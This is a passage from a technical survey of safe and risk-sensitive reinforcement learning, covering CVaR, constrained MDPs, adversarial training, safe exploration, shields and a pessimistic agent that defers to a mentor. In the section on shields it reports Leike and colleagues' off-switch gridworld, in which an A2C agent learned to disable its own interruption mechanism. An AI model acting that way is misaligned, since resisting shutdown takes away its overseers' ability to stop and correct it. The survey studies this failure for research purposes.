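| Lowest average if A's chance of −100 may be up to 1.5% | 8.35 | 8 | 8.5 | C |
| Average, with at most a 2% chance of −100 | 8.9 | 8 | 8.5 | A |
| Average, with at most a 0.5% chance of −100 | excluded | 8 | 8.5 | C |

"Worst case" can mean the worst outcome or the worst model, and the two meanings lead to different choices here. An agent that considers only the worst outcome rejects C because it sometimes yields 4. An agent that guards against a wrong estimate of A's danger, as in a robust MDP, rejects A but accepts C.

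The agent's choice depends as much on a criterion's settings as on the criterion itself. An agent that uses the certainty equivalent chooses A if β is above about −0.0055, B if β is below about −0.30, and C in between. An agent that uses CVaR chooses A if it averages over more than the worst 60% of outcomes, B if it averages over less than the worst half, and C in between.

Many risk-sensitive methods penalise variance. García and Fernández object that this penalty applies equally to unusually high and unusually low returns. For example, a policy that returns 7.8 with probability 0.99 and 117.8 otherwise has the same mean and variance as policy A. A variance penalty therefore ranks the two equally, although the first never returns less than 7.8.

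### Limits on expected cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* is an MDP in which each step has a cost, separate from the reward, and the policy's expected discounted cost J_C(π) has a limit d. The agent maximises its expected discounted reward J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d. In the example, the cost is 1 if the −100 loss occurs and 0 otherwise, so J_C(π) is the probability of that loss.

The usual method, which Andam and colleagues also use, is to solve the *Lagrangian* problem:

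max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ[J_C(π) − d].

The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. If a policy's cost exceeds the limit, the minimum over λ is minus infinity, which rules the policy out. A learning algorithm alternates between improving the policy with λ fixed and adjusting λ, raising it if the cost is above the limit and lowering it if the cost is below.

With a limit of 0.5%, the solution has a penalty of 40. At any lower penalty the agent prefers A and breaks the limit, and at any higher penalty it prefers C. At exactly 40 it is indifferent between them, and the best policy chooses each half the time. This mixture has a 0.5% chance of the loss and earns 8.7 on average, while C earns 8.5. The table's choice of C therefore assumes that the agent cannot randomise. The agent randomises here to use up its permitted risk, not to hide its choice from anyone.

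García and Fernández criticise some risk-sensitive methods for distorting the agent's estimates of long-term value. A constraint avoids this by keeping reward and cost separate, and the Lagrange multiplier λ shows how much reward the agent would lose if the limit were slightly stricter. Constraints can also express rules that have no natural equivalent in units of reward. New York State's tax department used a constrained learner to plan tax collection within legal, business and resource limits.

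A limit on expected cost applies to the average over many runs and gives no guarantee about any single run. If each run has a 0.5% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 independent runs is 99.3%. To keep that chance below 1%, the designer would need to limit the chance of disaster in each run to about one in 100,000. A limit on expected cost also treats a cost of 1 with probability 1% the same as a cost of 100 with probability 0.01%.

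Discounting weakens the limit further. At γ = 0.99, an accident at step 500 counts 0.0066 times as much as one at the start, so a policy can satisfy the limit by postponing accidents. The policy may also exceed the limit if the environment changes after training.

### Training against a learned adversary

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* treats modelling errors as extra forces on the system and trains an adversary to apply them. Because the adversary keeps learning, it can look for the disturbances that the current policy handles worst, so the learner trains mostly on runs with low rewards. This resembles optimizing CVaR, except that the designer sets the adversary's powers instead of the fraction of worst outcomes to focus on.

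The method has known weaknesses. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reviews earlier findings that training can be unstable even for linear systems with quadratic costs, that optimising both players together is fundamentally hard, and that the original method has no explicit measure of risk. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) tries to stabilise training with a curriculum for the adversary's rationality. In the reactive model, this would correspond to varying |β| during training.

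*Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the learner averse to risk as well. In a car-racing simulator, the trained adversary could force the car into a wall and provided a better training signal than random disturbances. The risk-averse learner had substantially fewer catastrophes in tests than agents trained without an adversary. That comparison does not separate the effect of risk aversion from that of the adversary.

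*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes another version, in which the learner commits to a policy first and the adversary responds. This matches an environment that knows the agent's policy, as when the agent commits itself in Ortega and Legg's game. The learner's and adversary's goals need not be exact opposites.

### Performance in changed conditions

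The lava gridworld of Leike and colleagues shows how an agent can fail without any adversary. The agent had to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. It trained on a single layout, and in the test the bridge was one square further up or down. The agent received 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step, and an episode lasted at most 100 steps. In the test, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

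Leike and colleagues suggest two remedies. The agent can watch for the lava and react, or it can choose a route that stays as far from the lava as possible. A risk-sensitive objective does not automatically make the agent choose the more distant route. Moves in the training layout are deterministic, so a fixed route's CVaR and certainty equivalent both equal its ordinary return. The agent has a reason to keep its distance only if it takes its own random moves into account or gives some probability to a different layout. A KL-limited adversary does not help either, because it cannot produce a layout that the training model rules out.

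These results are now mainly of historical interest, because A2C and Rainbow had no mechanism for robustness. Newer methods build it into training. The RaC methods of Andam and colleagues impose a constraint that the return under the worst attack on the agent's observations must stay above a set level. Older methods that penalise fragility with a fixed weight λ are a special case of this approach.

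The high returns under attack reported earlier came at a price in normal conditions. For each task, the table compares the method with the highest normal return and the one that did best under attack:

| Task | Best normal return | Same method under attack | Best return under attack | Same method's normal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,903 (RaC-Radial) | 3,728 | 4,802 (RaC-SA) | 4,983 |
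| Hopper | 3,555 (SA-Reg) | 1,129 | 1,487 (RaC-Radial) | 2,617 |
| Walker2d | 6,403 (WocaR-RL) | 185 | 4,644 (RaC-Radial) | 5,585 |

The more robust method's normal return is 13% to 26% below the best. In Walker2d this loss is worthwhile, because the return under attack is 25 times as high. In Hopper, attacks still reduce the most robust method's normal return by over 40%.

Thorough testing of this kind takes a lot of computing time. Training one of these policies takes two to three hours, but testing one method on one task against all the attackers took about 1,382 hours of processor time. A developer who tests against fewer attackers risks overestimating a policy's robustness.

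*RobustRLlib* (2026) presents a library of algorithms and tests for locomotion, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies errors in the reward, using both entropy and KL objectives. It reports that its method learns faster than standard reward-robust training, and its tests include a simulated robot hand.

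### Safety while learning

An agent may cause many accidents while learning a safe policy. Leike and colleagues tested this in a second gridworld, where a robot had to reach a goal on an island without touching the water, even during training. The Rainbow and A2C agents both learned to reach the goal, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times. The robot could observe its distance from the nearest water, but neither algorithm had a way to use this information.

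Villalobos-Arias and colleagues distinguish *domain risk*, which comes from chance in the environment, from *exploration risk*, which comes from the agent not yet having learned which actions have bad results. The water is an exploration risk, and a robot that knows the island can avoid it completely. The −100 loss under policy A is a domain risk, which remains however much the agent learns.

A cautious objective can fail to prevent the first accident. In Heger's worst-case version of Q-learning, which García and Fernández describe, the agent never raises its estimate of an option's value. After each step, it compares the old estimate with the new reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and keeps the smaller. Suppose this agent chooses repeatedly among A, B and C, always taking the option with the highest estimate, and starts with estimates above 10. It soon prefers A, which usually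 pays 10, and keeps choosing it until it loses 100, as it eventually must. It then chooses C until C pays 4, and only then settles on B, the safest option.

Robust planning has a similar problem. Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that it usually assumes the agent already knows all the transition probabilities approximately. To learn them from experience, the agent would have to visit every failure state that the robust policy is meant to avoid.

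An agent can also learn a policy that would be safe only if it stopped exploring. In another of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent could drink whisky for a reward of 5 on its way to gold worth 50. Drinking the whisky made 90% of the agent's later moves random. Standard Rainbow drank it because its learning rule estimates the value of acting without random exploration. A version with the Sarsa rule, which takes into account the exploratory moves the agent makes, learned to avoid the whisky.

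García and Fernández conclude that an agent in a high-risk environment cannot avoid every dangerous state without outside knowledge, because an agent that explores at random has to visit a state before it can label it dangerous. One source of outside knowledge is a fixed set of past data. *RobustRLlib* includes methods that learn only from this kind of data, such as 1,741 episodes of a spacecraft-landing game. These methods cause no new accidents during training, but they cannot try anything missing from the data.

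### Safe baselines and shields

Another approach starts with a policy that already works. In the 2009 reinforcement-learning competition, the winner of the helicopter task began with neural networks that copied error-free teachers. García and Fernández developed an algorithm that improves an imperfect but robust starting policy (*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*). They tested it on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and business management.

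A safe baseline limits the danger only while the agent stays close to it, and rare disasters make it hard to tell whether a change is an improvement. Suppose the baseline is B and the agent considers switching to A without knowing how often A loses 100. A is better on average if this happens less than 1.8% of the time. To rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, the agent would need 164 trials without losing 100. At the true rate of 1%, that many trials would include 1.6 such losses on average, and the agent has only a 19% chance of seeing none.

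A *shield* checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces the action if it looks dangerous. Leike and colleagues mention a similar idea, a "fail-safe" policy that takes over when the agent is about to violate a constraint. A shield works only if it recognises danger in time and always has a safe alternative. It may also block harmless actions that the agent needs to learn from. A person can play the same role, but Cohen and Hutter warn that people may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never take those actions themselves.

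The agent must also learn correctly from the overrides without learning to prevent them. In Leike and colleagues' off-switch gridworld, the agent had a 50% chance of being stopped on its way to the goal, but it could press a button to disable the mechanism. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow avoided this only after the researchers changed the program to learn from the action actually carried out instead of the one the agent had proposed. Rainbow's learning rule does not depend on who chose the action, which helped here even though it had led the agent to drink the whisky.

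### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter combine a worst-case objective with outside help. Their agent keeps a list of possible models of the world and of its mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. It updates the probability of each model by Bayes' rule. At every step it does the following:

1. Take the most probable world-models until their total probability exceeds a set level, such as 95%.
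2. Find the policy with the highest worst-case value over these models. Values are discounted average rewards between 0 and 1.
3. Draw one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculate how well the mentor would do in that world.
4. Let the mentor act if the mentor's value exceeds the worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if the worst-case value is zero. Otherwise, follow the policy from the second step.

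For example, if the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2 and the mentor's value is higher by 0.5, the agent asks for help 25% of the time. If the difference falls to 0.1, it asks 5% of the time.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking for help approaches zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given event, even if the designer has not described the event in advance. The proof uses a model that agrees with reality until the event happens and then gives a reward of zero forever. As long as the agent considers this model, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero.

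The guarantee fails with probability at most (1 − c) / w, where c is the level of pessimism and w is the initial probability of that altered model. If w is 1 in 100,000, a pessimism level of 95% gives no guarantee, because the bound is above 1. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 1%, c must be at least 99.99999%. A long initial period with the mentor in control can raise w, which allows a lower c.

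The results assume that the lists include the true world and the true mentor, that all actual rewards exceed some positive minimum, and that the altered model is simple enough to be on the list. The agent also depends on the mentor, who may cause the event when asked to act. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent requires too much computation to run except in very simple cases. Their performance results concern the distant future and put no limit on how often the agent asks for help before then.

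The agent can depart from its mentor's behaviour. Suppose choosing heads gives a reward of 1 and choosing tails gives 0.5, and the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between them. However pessimistic the agent is, it will choose heads more than half the time in the long run. This is an improvement if the rewards are fixed, but the mentor may have been randomising because someone was trying to predict its choices.

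### Environments that exploit predictability

Safe reinforcement learning and planning for unknown intentions use much of the same mathematics. The Lagrangian problem, adversarial training and Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent all maximise a quantity that something else minimises. Most of these methods do not model an environment that responds to the agent's private strategy, as the friend and the foe do in the example with two boxes.

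A safety rule can make an agent easier to exploit in such an environment. Suppose a foe predicts the agent's policy, and opening box two has a cost of 1. If a shield always blocks box two, the foe can put the reward there every time and the agent wins nothing. With an expected-cost limit of 0.2, the agent can open box two at most 20% of the time, so the best win rate it can guarantee is 20%, compared with 50% without the limit. Bell and colleagues give a similar example, in which other drivers take advantage of self-driving cars that they know are cautious.

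Pessimism alone does not solve this. Cohen and Hutter's world-models can depend on the full history and the agent's current action, but not on the probability with which the agent chose it. Their pessimistic policy is also always pure. They justify this with a result that some pure policy is always optimal, but that result holds for a single world-model and not, in general, for the worst of several. Their agent's own policy can therefore never be the coin toss that maximin recommends in the two-box game.

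Adversarial training comes closer, because the adversary learns from the agent's behavior. But it prepares the agent for opposition and gives it no reason to become predictable to a friend. Cohen and Hutter's agent has a potential friend in its mentor, but the designer chooses the mentor and has to judge whether it is trustworthy.

### How much caution is too much

Critics of robust and risk-sensitive methods argue that they make agents too cautious to be useful. García and Fernández cite an experiment in which Gaskett tested Heger's worst-case Q-learning in a grid with a cliff and random slips. The agent's extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. Gaskett then tried a compromise that gave equal weight to the best and worst next actions. The agent was just as pessimistic, but it did sometimes reach the goal. In a portfolio problem, Castro and colleagues found that optimizing a ratio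 of return to risk produced a policy that almost never bought the riskier asset.

A badly chosen uncertainty set can have the same effect. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) notes that earlier adversarial methods assume a well-chosen set. If the adversary can create conditions in which every policy fails, all policies have the same worst case, and the agent has no basis for choosing between them. The paper's method is meant to produce a policy that suits the real environment even when the adversary can choose unrealistically hard conditions.

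However, caution sometimes lowers the average return only slightly. García and Fernández reproduce an example from Heger in which one policy has an average return of 311 + 2γ and a worst case of 44 + 2γ, while the other has an average and worst-case return of 310 + 2γ. An agent that maximizes its worst-case return chooses the second policy, giving up one unit on average to avoid a possible shortfall of 266. Heger also proposed a milder criterion, which ignores the lowest returns when their probability is below a chosen level. This makes the agent less pessimistic, but it may remove protection against the disasters the designer fears.

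A designer can judge caution by how much payoff is lost for each disaster prevented. Switching from A to C lowers the average payoff by 0.4 and prevents one disaster per 100 choices, so each disaster prevented lowers the total payoff by 40, even after counting the loss of 100 that it avoids. Switching from A to B lowers the total by 90 per disaster prevented. B is therefore overcautious for a designer who cares only about preventing the −100 loss, but it could be right for one who also needs every payoff to be above 4.

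Refusing to act is not always safe either. A helicopter that stops controlling its rotors will crash. Leike and colleagues designed their scores so that an agent that does nothing may rank below one that reaches the goal unsafely. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids paralysis by asking its mentor to act when every available policy has a worst-case value of zero. This requires an available mentor who knows what to do, which would be hard to arrange for a system that must respond within milliseconds.

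Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that a very pessimistic agent could still outperform people. An agent that is 99% pessimistic should be able to use any pattern that its evidence makes more than 99% certain, and they think people often miss such patterns. The argument is plausible for patterns that appear in ordinary data, but it doesn't apply to those the agent could find only by experimenting. A pessimist that starts with B may never try C, which yields 0.5 more on average. The agent can learn from the results if its mentor sometimes chooses C, but if the mentor always chooses B, the agent can satisfy Cohen and Hutter's performance guarantee without ever discovering that C is better.
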